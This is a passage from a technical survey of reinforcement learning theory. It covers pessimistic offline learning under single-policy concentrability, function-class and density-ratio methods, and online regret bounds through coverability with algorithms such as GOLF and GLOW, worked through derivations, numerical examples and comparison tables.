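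With probability at least 1−δ/2, every average is within its penalty of the true mean. The learner chooses the action with the highest average minus penalty. For N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the penalties are about 0.1 for the common action and 3.2 for the rare one. The learner now chooses the rare action only if its one recorded reward exceeds about 4.1, which happens with probability about 0.00002.

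Pessimism has a cost if the rare action is the better one. The table gives the expected loss in both cases.

| Rule | Common action is better | Rare action is better |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Highest lower bound | 0.00002 | 0.98 |

The pessimistic learner almost always chooses the common action, so it loses nearly the full difference in the second case. Its guarantee is relative to what the data cover, and here they barely cover the optimal action.

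### The basic inequality

Let J(π) be the expected total reward of π from the start, and Ĵ(π) an estimate of it. If an ordinary learner picks the policy π̂ with the highest estimate, its loss against a comparison policy π satisfies

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ [J(π) − Ĵ(π)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The second bracket is the amount by which the value of the chosen policy π̂ is overestimated. Since π̂ could be any policy, bounding this term requires accurate value estimates for all policies.

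Now suppose the learner has lower estimates L(π) ≤ J(π) for all policies and picks the π̂ that maximizes L. Then

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π) − L(π̂) ≤ J(π) − L(π).

Only the comparison policy remains on the right-hand side. The lower estimates of other policies' values may be far below the true values, but they must never exceed them.

This motivates the single-policy concentrability coefficient

C* = max over s, a of d^{π*}(s,a)/μ(s,a),

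where d^{π*} is the discounted occupancy measure of an optimal policy. C* is at most C. With a single state and step, C* is 1/μ(a*) for the best action a*. About N/C* of the recorded rewards then come from a*, and the loss is at most twice the penalty of a*. Chen and colleagues obtain the bound

loss ≤ 4·√(C*·ln(4A/δ)/N),

which holds with probability at least 1−δ once N ≥ 8C*·ln(2/δ). The learner does not need to know C*. The same argument works for any other comparison policy, so if the data miss the optimal policy but cover a decent one, the learner does about as well as the decent one.

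### Several steps

For problems with finitely many states, Chen and colleagues trace pessimistic value iteration to *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) and *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*. The algorithm estimates the transition probabilities by their frequencies P̂ in the data and repeatedly applies

Q(s,a) ← max{r(s,a) + γ·Σ P̂(s′|s,a)·V(s′) − b(s,a), 0}, with V(s) = max over a of Q(s,a).

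The penalty b(s,a) bounds the error from using P̂ instead of the true P, and it is large for pairs with few transitions. The final V is then never higher than the true value of its greedy policy. Along the path of π*, each step adds at most 2b(s,a) to the shortfall, so

loss ≤ 2/(1−γ) · E[b(s,a)], with (s,a) drawn from d^{π*}.

The penalty is roughly 1/((1−γ)·√(N·μ(s,a))), and μ(s,a) ≥ d^{π*}(s,a)/C*. Substituting this bound on μ leaves a sum of √d^{π*} over the S states, because a deterministic optimal policy takes one action in each. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the sum is at most √S. Up to logarithms, the loss is at most about 2·√(S·C*/N)/(1−γ)², and bringing this bound down to ε requires N on the order of S·C*/((1−γ)⁴ε²). The number of actions appears only in logarithms.

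The bound in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* has (1−γ)⁵ in place of (1−γ)⁴. Its algorithm uses fresh transitions in each of about 1/(1−γ) rounds, to keep the value estimates independent of the data that update them. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reuse all the data in every round and base the penalty on the estimated variance of the next state's value. These two changes reduce the requirement to the order of

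S·C*/((1−γ)³ε²).

For γ = 0.9, this is 100 times smaller than the earlier bound. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on this scaling by more than logarithmic factors. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, C* = 2 and ε = 1 on a value scale of 10, the formula gives 2 million transitions, fewer than the 10 million transition probabilities in the model. The learner can therefore find a good policy without an accurate model of the whole environment. However, the formula leaves out a constant factor, which Li and colleagues set at about 3 million in their proof, so the theorem describes how the data requirement scales but can't be used to plan the size of a data set.

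Li and colleagues' bound holds for every ε, including large ones. An earlier finite-horizon algorithm reached the optimal order, H⁴·S·C*/ε², only when the sample size exceeded the order of H⁹·S·C*. With a horizon of H = 20 steps, H⁹ is about 5 × 10¹¹.

Li and colleagues also replace C* with a smaller, clipped coefficient:

C*_clip = max over s, a of min{d^{π*}(s,a), 1/S}/μ(s,a).

Suppose there are 100 states, and the optimal policy spends 90.1% of its time in one of them and 0.1% in each of the others. The data contain the optimal action in the first state with probability 0.1 and in each of the others with probability 0.001. The first state makes C* equal to 9.01, even though a tenth of the data is plenty for estimating one state-action pair. The clipped coefficient C*_clip is 1, which cuts the required sample size by a factor of nine. In the derivation above, a pair with d^{π*} > 1/S needs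 only μ ≥ 1/(S·C*_clip) for its contribution to stay within the same bound.

### Data from a near-expert

If C* = 1, the data distribution equals the occupancy measure of the optimal policy, and the learner could just copy the recorded actions. In general, at most a fraction 1 − 1/C* of the data comes from anything else. For one-step problems with S ≥ 2 states, *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* gives a loss on the order of

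√(S·(C*−1)/N) + S/N,

up to logarithms, and a matching lower bound. The second term accounts for states in which the data never show the best action. With 100 states and 10,000 transitions, the expression is 0.11 for C* = 2, 0.02 for C* = 1.01 and 0.01 for C* = 1. The same pessimistic algorithm achieves all of these without knowing how good the data are.

For problems with many steps, the upper bound is proportional to S/N if C* is less than 1 + 1/N and to √(S·C*/N) otherwise. The lower bound contains C*−1 instead of C*, and the paper conjectures that pessimistic value iteration matches it.

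With a single state, copying the most frequent action can be much better than pessimism. If the best action makes up 80% of 100 recorded choices on average, copying has an expected loss of at most about 2 × 10^(−10), while the bound for the pessimistic rule is around 0.1 or more. Once C* exceeds 2, the best action may no longer be the most frequent, and copying can fail completely. The paper proves that no setting of the confidence level makes the pessimistic rule optimal in both situations.

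### Pessimism with a function class

Counting transitions is impossible when most states appear at most once. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) obtains lower estimates from a function class F instead. For each policy π in a class Π, the algorithm keeps the functions in F whose estimated Bellman residual under T^π is small. The estimate subtracts the squared error of the best-fitting function in F, as in the previous section, to remove the variance of the targets. The lower estimate of J(π) is the lowest value at the start among the remaining functions. The algorithm returns the policy with the highest lower estimate.

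If Q^π is among the remaining functions, the estimate cannot exceed J(π). To see how far below it can be, add up the residuals of any function f along a run of π. All the intermediate values cancel, which leaves

f(s₀,π) − J(π) = 1/(1−γ) · E_{d^π}[f − T^π f].

Here s₀ is the starting state and f(s₀,π) is the average of f there over π's actions. The loss against π is therefore at most 1/(1−γ) times the root-mean-square residual under d^π. Moving from d^π to the data requires only a bound on

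C_F(π) = max over f in F of E_{d^π}[(f − T^π f)²] / E_μ[(f − T^π f)²].

This residual-based coefficient is never larger than the largest density ratio of π, because the change-of-measure inequality holds for every function, including these residuals. It can be finite even when the density ratio is infinite. For example, in the earlier tree with interchangeable nodes, C_F(π) is at most 441 if the data are spread evenly over the groups and actions and if F and Π treat interchangeable nodes alike.

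With realizability and completeness, the loss is at most ε·V_max once n is on the order of

C_F(π)·ln(|F||Π|/δ)/(ε²(1−γ)²).

For C_F(π) = 10, a million functions, a million policies, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, this is about 3 million transitions, up to a constant factor. The corresponding formula for FQI gave 170 million, mainly because it has an extra factor of 1/(1−γ)². For environments that are linear in d known features, Xie and colleagues reduce the sample size required in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* by a factor of order d when there are few actions.

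The guarantee also weakens gradually if coverage is incomplete. If the comparison policy spends 1% of its discounted time at state-action pairs missing from the data, the bound for γ = 0.9 gains a term of at most 0.19·V_max. This term is smaller if the functions that pass the test agree about those pairs. The analysis can split the policy's occupancy into covered and uncovered parts in whatever way gives the best bound, and the algorithm does not need to know the split.

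Covering one policy instead of all requires more of F, which must contain Q^π for every π in Π and be closed under every T^π, whereas FQI needs closure only under T. Searching over all policies and their surviving functions is also computationally inefficient, but Xie and colleagues give a practical variant with a somewhat weaker guarantee. The threshold for a small residual depends on how well F approximates the value functions, and the learner usually doesn't know this.

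Single-policy concentrability does not remove the earlier problem with continuous actions, because C* is also infinite when the optimal policy is deterministic and the exploration policy gives each individual action zero probability. In 2023, Xiaohong Chen, Zhengling Qi and Runzhe Wan proposed STEEL, short for singularity-aware reinforcement learning, for data where absolute continuity fails. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of smooth functions under two distributions and is finite even when no density ratio exists. STEEL combines this distance with pessimism to limit the error from extrapolating to actions outside the data. Its guarantee does not require overlap, but it does require technical conditions that make such extrapolation possible.

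### Weakening both assumptions

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2022) shows that a learner can manage with single-policy coverage and realizability alone, if it is given a second function class that contains a density ratio. The paper's algorithm, PRO-RL, searches for the occupancy measure with the highest average reward. It writes this measure as w·μ, so the unknown is the ratio w. An occupancy measure must satisfy flow constraints, meaning that the probability of being in a state matches the probability of arriving there. Each constraint has a multiplier, and at the optimum the multipliers form the value function.

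PRO-RL also penalizes occupancy measures that are far from μ. An example shows why it needs such a penalty. From state A, "left" leads to B, which gives a reward of 1. "Right" leads to C, where one action gives 1 and the other gives 0, and the data do not include C. Both first actions are optimal for someone who knows which action to take in C, but the data do not show this, so the learner should go left. Without the penalty, the algorithm cannot distinguish the ratios for going left and right, even with unlimited data, because B and C have the same optimal value.

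The penalty slows learning. A statistical error of order 1/√n in the objective becomes an error of order n^(−1/4) in the learned ratio, so competing with the best policy for the penalized problem takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ transitions. Competing with the truly optimal policy requires shrinking the penalty's weight in proportion to ε. This raises the number of transitions to the order of 1/ε⁶, so halving the error takes 64 times as much data. The data must also cover the penalized problem's optimal policy, not just π*.

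Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Conservative Offline RL with General Function Approximation via Augmented Lagrangian*, return to the same example with 50% of the data on "right" and 25% each on "left" and B. A quadratic penalty on w then favors going right, because the average of w² is 1.5 for the ratio that goes right and 2 for the correct one. This is consistent with the theorem of Zhan and colleagues, which would require the data to cover C because the penalized policy sometimes goes right. Rashidinejad and colleagues instead penalize the mismatch between w·μ and the occupancy measure of the policy that w produces. Their algorithm, CORAL, needs only on the order of 1/ε² transitions. However, estimating the mismatch requires another function class that contains a suitable function for every candidate w, so the method again relies on an assumption about all candidates.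 It also needs either a class of transition models or a further auxiliary class.

Chen and Jiang (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability*, avoid such assumptions by requiring a gap of at least g between the values of the best and second-best actions in every state. The function class must contain Q*, and a second class must contain the density ratio of π*. The algorithm discards functions with gaps smaller than g and functions whose average residual is large under any of the candidate ratios. It then chooses the remaining function with the lowest value at the start and follows its greedy policy.

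To see what the gap does, suppose the chosen f has an average residual of zero at every step of π*. In the finite-horizon setting, adding up these residuals gives

max over a of f(s₀,a) − J(π*) = Σ_t E_{π*}[max over a of f(s_t,a) − f(s_t,π*(s_t))].

The right side cannot be negative, and the left side cannot be positive because Q* also passes the test and f has the lowest starting value of the functions that pass. Both sides are therefore zero, so f's greedy policy agrees with π* in every state π* visits. With a statistical error of η, the expected number of disagreements is at most η/g, and the loss is at most H·η/g. Since η shrinks as 1/√n, reaching a loss of ε takes on the order of 1/(g²ε²) transitions. Without a gap, the greedy policy could break a tie in favor of an action that leads to states outside the data.

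### Bellman completeness is not enough either

Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, prove that Bellman completeness cannot replace the density-ratio class and the gap. In their construction, the first choice is between two actions, which give a reward of 1 with probabilities ½ and ½ + Δ. The better action leads to a random state in a large group B, and the other to a random state in a large group A. Every state in group B leads to s_B, and every state in group A to s_A. At s_B, a safe action gives 1. At s_A, the safe action gives 0, one of two risky actions gives 1 and the other gives −2. The data contain both first actions equally often but only the safe action at s_A and s_B, so C* is at most 2.

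The class F has four functions, contains Q* and is complete. Because s_A and s_B have the same optimal value, F assigns the same value to both groups, so the learner cannot use it to tell which group a state belongs to. The learner also cannot tell which risky action is good, so it must reach s_B. It can find the right first action by comparing rewards, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² transitions, or by waiting until the same middle state appears in two kinds of transition, which takes on the order of the square root of the number of states. Until it has enough data for one of these methods, a learner that guesses the first action and plays safe loses about ½, however small Δ is.

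Under uniform coverage, the problem would be easy. The data would show which risky action at s_A is good, and a mistake at the first step would reduce the value by only Δ. The method of Xie and colleagues is consistent with the result because it requires a function class that contains the Q-functions of all candidate policies. The policy that always plays safe has different values in the two groups, so its Q-function distinguishes them.

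Liu and colleagues conclude that a learner must both estimate Q* and choose a policy that is safe given the remaining uncertainty. Chen and Jiang's algorithm chooses the most pessimistic function, which can lead to an unsafe policy. Suppose two functions remain. One gives actions x and y the values 1 and 0, and the other gives them 0.49 and 0.51. The second has the lower maximum, so the learner picks y and loses 1 if the first function is correct. Picking x would lose at most 0.02. Liu and colleagues' algorithm instead looks for a policy with a small worst-case loss, and gives less weight to candidate environments that fit the remaining functions poorly.

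When Q* has a gap, this method adapts to it without being given its size. The method also works for regularized rewards, which subtract a penalty for departing from a reference policy. With regularization, a small error in the policy lowers the value only in proportion to the square of the error, and the number of samples needed scales as 1/ε², down from 1/ε⁴ in an earlier analysis. Either condition, the gap or the regularization, can be combined with completeness or with a density-ratio class.

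The table compares the assumptions. The last column shows how the number of transitions depends on ε, leaving out the horizon, coverage and class sizes.

| Result | Data cover | Function classes contain | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FQI | All policies | Q*; complete under T | 1/ε² |
| Xie and colleagues | One comparison policy | Q^π for all π in Π; complete under every T^π | 1/ε² |
| Zhan and colleagues, penalized objective | Penalized optimal policy | Its value function and density ratio | 1/ε⁴ |
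| Zhan and colleagues, original objective | π* and penalized optimal policy | Penalized value function and density ratio | 1/ε⁶ |
| Rashidinejad and colleagues | π* | V*, density ratio of π*, auxiliary functions for every w | 1/ε² |
| Chen and Jiang, 2022 | π* | Q* with gap g, density ratio of π* | 1/(g²ε²) |
| Liu and colleagues, upper bounds | π* | Q* with a gap or regularized rewards; completeness or density ratio | 1/ε² |
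| Liu and colleagues, lower bound | π* | Q*; complete under T; no fixed gap | No bound independent of the number of states |

### Reasons to keep uniform coverage

The simplicity of FQI is a good reason to want data that cover every policy. With such data, FQI competes with the best policy overall by repeating an ordinary regression, without a confidence set, density-ratio class or tuned penalty. Rashidinejad and colleagues note that reliable measures of uncertainty are hard to obtain for nonlinear function classes such as neural networks, and that existing heuristics have proved unreliable in experiments. A penalty that is too small lets the learner overestimate values again, and one that is too large makes it ignore good actions.

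Zhan and colleagues write that FQI's guarantees require all-policy concentrability and completeness. The known proofs do require both, but the results the paper cites are upper bounds, which show that the assumptions are sufficient, not that FQI fails without uniform coverage. Chen and Jiang's 2019 tree shows that no algorithm has a polynomial guarantee for all environments, not that FQI fails whenever C is large. FQI can succeed in the tree with interchangeable nodes, where C is more than a million. The two-action example proves that single-policy coverage is not sufficient for FQI, even with C* close to 1 and a complete class.

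Model selection is another reason to want broader coverage. Comparing policies from several algorithms requires estimating the value of each, including the bad ones, and data that cover only π* may contain little information about them. Chen and Jiang's 2022 method offers a partial substitute. Even without a gap, its lowest starting value is an accurate estimate of J(π*). If a candidate's own value can be measured some other way, such as in a short trial, comparing it with this estimate shows whether the candidate is near-optimal.

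Uniform coverage is still not a safer assumption about data that already exist. Since C* is at most C, a pessimistic learner with suitable function classes also competes with the best policy when uniform coverage holds. When uniform coverage fails, the learner is still guaranteed to compete with the policies the data do cover, while the guarantee for FQI becomes vacuous. This advantage is specific to offline learning. Single-policy coverage does not by itself make online exploration efficient, although coverage by a reference policy also matters in training language models.

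## From an error bound in each round to a bound on total regret, 2022 to 2026

An offline learner chooses one policy at the end, and only that policy's loss counts. When a learner acts while it learns, the loss of every policy it tries along the way counts too. Suppose it plays T episodes, or rounds, of H steps each and follows policy π_t in round t. Its regret is the sum of the losses J(π*) − J(π_t) over all rounds. If regret grows in proportion to √T, the average loss per round halves whenever the number of rounds quadruples.

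From here on, T is the number of rounds, not the Bellman operator, t counts rounds, and h counts steps. A value estimate f consists of one function f_h for each step. Its Bellman residual g_h is f_h minus the sum of the immediate reward and the expected value of the best next action, as estimated by f_{h+1}.

### Adding up the losses of the rounds

If the data cover every policy in every round, the regret bound takes only a few lines. Let π_f be the greedy policy of f, and let f(start) be the highest value that f₁ gives to any action in the starting state. The loss of π_f splits into two parts:

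J(π*) − J(π_f) = [J(π*) − f(start)] + [f(start) − J(π_f)].

The greedy policy always takes the action that the Bellman target assumes. Adding up the residuals along a run of π_f, as in the previous section, therefore shows that the second bracket equals Σ_h E[g_h], with the averages taken under d_h^{π_f}. The optimal policy may take actions that f considers inferior, so the same sum along a run of π* gives only an inequality:

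J(π*) − f(start) ≤ −Σ_h E[g_h], with the averages taken under d_h^{π*}.

Together, the two brackets contain 2H averages of residuals. Suppose the estimate of round t has a root-mean-square residual of at most ε_t at every step, under a distribution that covers every policy with coefficient C. By the change-of-measure inequality, each average is then at most √C·ε_t in absolute value, so

J(π*) − J(π_t) ≤ 2H√C·ε_t.

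With t transitions per step, regression over a complete class typically gives ε_t = √(β/t), where β grows with ln|F| and with the squared range of the values. Since the sum of 1/√t over t = 1, …, T is at most 2√T,

regret ≤ Σ_t 2H√(Cβ/t) ≤ 4H√(CβT).

If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the regret cannot exceed TH. For Cβ = 100, the bound is 4% of this maximum after a million rounds and 0.13% after a billion.

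The coverage assumption is much more demanding here than for a fixed data set. It must hold in every round, including the first few, and for policies that the learner has not yet computed. After one round, the data contain only what the first policy visited. Coverage remains a problem as the learner improves, because a learner that settles on a good policy mostly collects data about that policy, and the share of everything else in its data shrinks.

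### Paying for the coverage

The learner could supply the coverage itself by exploring in some of the rounds. Suppose it knows an exploratory policy, possibly a random mixture of several, whose data cover every policy with coefficient C. It runs this policy in a fraction η of the rounds, spread evenly, and plays its current greedy policy in the others. The exploratory distribution then has weight η in the accumulated data, so these data cover every policy with coefficient C/η. If an exploratory round can lose as much as H, the two costs add up to

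regret ≤ ηTH + 4H√(CβT/η).

More exploration raises the first term and lowers the second. The sum is smallest at η = (4Cβ/T)^(1/3), where it equals

3H·(4Cβ)^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

For Cβ = 100 and a million rounds, the best η is about 7%, and the bound is 22% of the maximum regret instead of 4%. After a billion rounds, the bound is 2.2% instead of 0.13%.

This calculation concerns one simple scheme and does not rule out better ones. It assumes that the learner knows T and a suitable exploratory policy, and that exploring incurs as much regret as possible. Keeping η fixed as T grows would be worse, because the first term would then be proportional to T. Haußmann and colleagues prove a similar lower bound for their version of FQI, whose data-collecting policy explores the whole range of actions with a fixed minimum density. Unless almost all actions are optimal, this policy's regret grows at least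 in proportion to the number of transitions, however accurate the value estimates are. Letting the minimum density tend to zero avoids this, but the policy may then try some ranges of actions too rarely for the data to cover them well.

### Coverability

In 2022, Xie and colleagues asked whether it helps an online learner if a good data distribution merely exists. The learner does not know this distribution and cannot draw samples from it. They define the coverability coefficient as the smallest uniform concentrability coefficient that any choice of data distributions μ₁, …, μ_H could achieve:

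C_cov = min over μ₁, …, μ_H of [max over π, h, s, a of d_h^π(s,a)/μ_h(s,a)].

Here π ranges over a policy class Π, which for their main result contains the greedy policies of the functions in F. An equivalent formula does without a data distribution:

C_cov = max over h of Σ_{s,a} max over π of d_h^π(s,a).

To compute it, we find the highest probability with which any policy visits each state-action pair at step h, add up these probabilities for each step, and take the largest sum.

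The proof treats each step separately. If μ_h achieves the coefficient C_cov, every policy visits each pair with probability at most C_cov·μ_h(s,a). The same is true of the highest probability over all policies, and adding up over the pairs gives at most C_cov, because the probabilities under μ_h add up to 1. For the other direction, let M be the sum of the highest probabilities, and set

μ_h(s,a) = [max over π of d_h^π(s,a)]/M.

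This is a probability distribution, and no policy's density ratio against it exceeds M.

Suppose Π contains two policies, which visit three pairs with probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). The highest probabilities of the three pairs add up to 1.6, and the data distribution (0.375, 0.25, 0.375) keeps every density ratio at or below 1.6. Playing the two policies equally often would give the distribution (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), for which the largest ratio is 2. Coverability measures how little the policies overlap, and for two policies it ranges from 1 when they are identical to 2 when they have no pair in common.

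In the combination lock with 20 steps, a policy is always either at the current position of the lock or in the dead end, and it has two actions in either state. The sum for each step has at most four terms, none larger than 1, so C_cov ≤ 4. In the same environment, data from random actions had a coefficient of more than a million. In the tree with A^H leaves, C_cov is at least A^H.

### Acting on the most optimistic estimate

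Xie and colleagues prove their result for an existing algorithm, GOLF, which Chi Jin, Qinghua Liu and Sobhan Miryoosefi introduced in 2021. GOLF maintains a confidence set, which at first is the whole class F. Each round has three steps:

1. From the confidence set, choose the function f^(t) that predicts the highest total reward from the start.
2. Play its greedy policy π_t for one episode and record the transitions.
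3. Keep only the functions whose squared error against their own Bellman targets, summed over all recorded transitions, exceeds that of the best fit in F by at most β at every step.

The pessimistic learner of the previous section used a similar test, but then relied on the lowest remaining value. An online learner can be optimistic because it can test its predictions. If f^(t) predicts too high a value, π_t collects data that reveal the error, at least on average.

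In the analysis, the total reward of an episode is at most 1, and β is a constant times ln(TH|F|/δ). If F is complete, two statements hold in all rounds with probability at least 1−δ. The confidence set always contains Q*, and the residual of f^(t) is small under the earlier policies:

Σ_{i<t} E[(g_h^(t))²] ≤ c·β, with the i-th average taken under d_h^{π_i},

where c is a constant.

Since Q* stays in the set and f^(t) predicts the highest value, f^(t)(start) is at least J(π*). The first bracket in the loss is therefore never positive, which leaves

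J(π*) − J(π_t) ≤ Σ_h E[g_h^(t)], with the averages taken under d_h^{π_t}.

Pessimism removed the learned policy from the bound. Optimism instead removes the optimal policy π*, so the data no longer have to cover it. The learner still needs to control the residual under the new policy π_t, but its data limit the residual only under earlier policies. In any single round, π_t may visit state-action pairs that no earlier policy visited. Coverability limits how often this can happen.

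### Why large errors must become rare

The notation below omits the step h, which is fixed. For a state-action pair z, let D_t(z) be the sum of d^{π_i}(z) over the rounds i < t, which is the expected number of visits to z before round t under these policies. If μ is the data distribution that achieves C_cov, then d^{π_t}(z) ≤ C_cov·μ(z) in every round. For each pair, the proof divides the rounds into an early and a late phase.

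In the early phase, or burn-in, D_t(z) is still below C_cov·μ(z). The data may contain no information about z, so the proof only bounds each residual by 1. The total error at z is then at most the expected number of visits to z during this phase. That number is below C_cov·μ(z) before the phase's last round, and the last round adds at most C_cov·μ(z), so the phase contributes at most 2C_cov·μ(z). Summing this bound over all pairs, including any that never leave the burn-in, gives 2C_cov.

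In the late phase, the past visits are numerous enough for a change of measure. Multiplying and dividing by √D_t(z) and applying Cauchy–Schwarz gives

Σ_t Σ_z d^{π_t}(z)·|g^(t)(z)| ≤ √(Σ_t Σ_z d^{π_t}(z)²/D_t(z)) · √(Σ_t Σ_z D_t(z)·g^(t)(z)²),

where the left side and the first root include each pair only from the start of its late phase. The second root is at most √(cβT), because for each round the sum over z is the accumulated squared residual that GOLF keeps below c·β.

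The first root measures how much the new policies differ from the earlier ones. In the late phase, D_t(z) is at least half of D_t(z) + C_cov·μ(z). Define

u_t(z) = d^{π_t}(z)/(D_t(z) + C_cov·μ(z)).

One of the two factors d^{π_t}(z) in the square is at most the highest probability with which any policy visits z. The sum under the first root is therefore at most

2·Σ_z [max over π of d^π(z)]·Σ_t u_t(z).

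Each u_t(z) lies between 0 and 1, so it is at most 2·ln(1 + u_t(z)). Moreover, 1 + u_t(z) is the ratio of D_{t+1}(z) + C_cov·μ(z) to D_t(z) + C_cov·μ(z). When we add up the logarithms, all but the first and last terms cancel:

Σ_t u_t(z) ≤ 2·ln[(D_{T+1}(z) + C_cov·μ(z))/(C_cov·μ(z))] ≤ 2·ln(T+1).

After a million rounds, this sum is at most about 28 for every pair. By the second formula for C_cov, the highest probabilities add up to at most C_cov, so the first root is at most √(4C_cov·ln(T+1)). Adding both phases over the H steps gives

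regret ≤ 2H·C_cov + 2H√(c·C_cov·β·T·ln(T+1)).

Theorists call this a potential argument. A policy can be new at a state-action pair z only by adding substantially to the visits to that pair, which makes later policies less new there. In a million rounds, D_t(z) + C_cov·μ(z) can double at most about 20 times.

### What the regret bound requires

With the value of β inserted, the regret is at most on the order of

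H·√(C_cov·T·ln(TH|F|/δ)·ln T).

Up to logarithmic factors, this bound matches the one from the direct conversion with C_cov in place of C, and the learner needs no separate exploratory rounds. The covering distribution μ appears only in the proof. GOLF never estimates an occupancy measure, and its threshold β does not depend on C_cov. Unlike the direct conversion, the result bounds only the sum of the losses, so the loss in any single round can still be large.

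To obtain a single policy, the learner can use the policy from a randomly chosen round among the T rounds. The expected loss is then the regret divided by T, so a loss of ε requires on the order of H²·C_cov·ln|F|/ε² episodes, up to logarithms. For one-step decisions with A actions, C_cov is at most A, and by a known lower bound, no algorithm can in general achieve regret of a smaller order than √(AT·ln|F|).

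GOLF's guarantee depends on completeness. Other optimistic algorithms test average residuals instead of squared ones and need only realizability, but the potential argument does not work for them because positive and negative residuals can cancel. GOLF is also computationally inefficient, since choosing f^(t) requires optimizing over F subject to constraints at all H steps at once.

Value functions are important for exploiting coverability. Li considers learners that have only a class of policies, which may not contain an optimal one. Li constructs problems with constant coverability in which any such learner needs a number of samples exponential in the horizon, even with a simulator it can reset. Li takes the result as a formal version of the common belief that policy-learning methods cannot explore.

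*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) applies GOLF's guarantee to environments whose S observations come from X hidden states. The learner knows a class of maps from observations to hidden states, but not which map is correct. The paper shows that the guarantee's assumptions hold, with C_cov ≤ XA. If the class contains every map and each step's reward is at most 1, the regret over N total steps is at most of order H²√(XAS·N·ln X), up to logarithms. A lower bound of order √(HSN) matches this dependence on S and N, but the dependence on the horizon H and on X may not be optimal.

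Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi had analyzed GOLF with the Bellman–eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of policies and functions in which each function has a small average residual under all earlier policies but a large one under its own. In the earlier example with constant coverability and d irrelevant states, this dimension grows in proportion to d, but GOLF's regret grows only as √(ln d). An algorithm based on average residuals needs a number of episodes proportional to d in that example, so GOLF itself performs better there. Using squared residuals in the condition on earlier policies helps only partly. The dimension still counts how often the new residual exceeds a threshold and ignores by how much, and the resulting regret bound is of order T^(2/3). Xie and colleagues propose the sequential extrapolation coefficient, which adds up the squared average residual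 under each new policy divided by the larger of 1 and the accumulated squared residual under the earlier policies. Up to logarithms, it is at most C_cov, and it is also small whenever the Bellman–eluder dimension is small at sufficiently fine thresholds. *Eluder dimension* (2026) extends GOLF from squared error to other loss functions and measures the dimension only locally. In earlier regret bounds for logistic models, a problem-dependent factor in the leading term canceled their advantage on problems with small costs, and this approach avoids that factor.

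### Weaker coverage is not enough online

Pessimistic offline learners need only data that cover one good policy. The corresponding online condition would be that some distribution covers the optimal policy. Every environment satisfies this condition, because the optimal policy's own occupancy measure covers that policy with coefficient 1. The condition therefore does not exclude even the tree where finding the good leaf takes on the order of A^H episodes.

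Coverage of Bellman residuals is a more serious candidate. It requires a data distribution such that, for every f in F and every policy, the mean squared Bellman residuals of f, summed over the H steps, are at most C times as large under the policy as on the data. This condition suffices offline if F is complete. Xie and colleagues prove that it does not suffice online, again using a binary tree in which a single action at a single leaf gives a reward of 1. At each step, F contains every function that is 1 at one state-action pair and 0 elsewhere. The class is complete because the Bellman operator maps each such function to the one that is 1 at the preceding pair. Q* is 1 along the path to the reward and 0 elsewhere.

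Let the data distribution be the occupancy measure of the optimal policy. If f differs from Q*, then at the last step where they differ, f is 0 at the correct pair while its Bellman target is 1, so the squared residuals on the data add up to at least 1. Under any policy, the squared residuals add up to at most H, because each is at most 1. The coefficient is therefore at most H. With 20 steps, that bound is 20, but the learner has to search 2^20 final actions, or about a million.

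An offline learner is given data that already contain the rewarded path, while an online learner has to find it, and each failed attempt rules out only one final action. Xie and colleagues note that their construction depends on summing the residuals over the steps. In the example, the data may expose the error at a different step from the one where the policy encounters it. They leave open whether a similar lower bound holds when the data must cover the residuals at each step separately.

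### Density ratios in place of completeness

In offline learning, a class of density ratios can replace completeness. How to do this online is less obvious, because the data change in every round and a new policy's density ratio against early data is often infinite. *Harnessing Density Ratios for Online Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Foster and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem with an optimistic algorithm called GLOW.

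GLOW resembles GOLF but uses a different test. The Bellman residual of Q* is zero at every state-action pair, so its average is still zero after multiplying by any weight w(s,a). The learner can estimate a weighted average residual from single transitions, because the residual isn't squared and the randomness of the next state averages out. GLOW has a class W of weight functions and keeps a function f only if, for every w in W, the weighted average residual of f minus a penalty on the mean square of w is small. Suppose W contains the density ratio between the new policy's occupancy measure and the average occupancy measure of the earlier policies. Weighting the old data by this ratio turns their average residual into the average under the new policy, which we need for the regret bound.

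Since the ratio can be infinite, GLOW caps the weights in round t at γt, where γ is between 0 and 1. Capping causes an error only at pairs that the new policy visits much more often than the earlier ones did. By Markov's inequality, the probability that π_t visits such a pair is at most

(1/γ) · E[d^{π_t}(z)/D_{t+1}(z)], with z drawn from d^{π_t}.

This average may be close to 1 in a single round, but a version of the potential argument shows that the averages of all rounds add up to at most the order of C_cov·ln T. The caps therefore cost at most on the order of C_cov·ln T/γ per step in total. The statistical error costs about γT·ln(|F||W|/δ), because larger weights make the estimates noisier. Choosing γ to balance the two gives

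regret ≤ H·√(C_cov·T·ln(|F||W|/δ)), up to constants and logarithms.

This is close to GOLF's bound, even though F only has to contain Q*. But W must contain the ratios between each policy and every mixture of earlier policies that could arise. If W contains only the ratios between pairs of single policies, the number of episodes needed for a loss of ε rises from the order of H²·C_cov/ε² to H⁴·C_cov²/ε⁴. For H = 10, C_cov = 4 and ε = 0.1, these expressions are 40,000 and 1.6 billion, before the factors for the class sizes. Amortila and colleagues leave open whether a learner could do without W, using only coverability and a class that contains Q*.

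### Combining logged data with new episodes

GLOW is also not computationally efficient, because it too searches for the most optimistic function. Amortila and colleagues show that logged data can make this search unnecessary. In each round, their method, H₂O, runs an ordinary offline algorithm on a data set that is half logged and half collected online, plays the resulting policy for one episode, and adds the new transitions to the online data.

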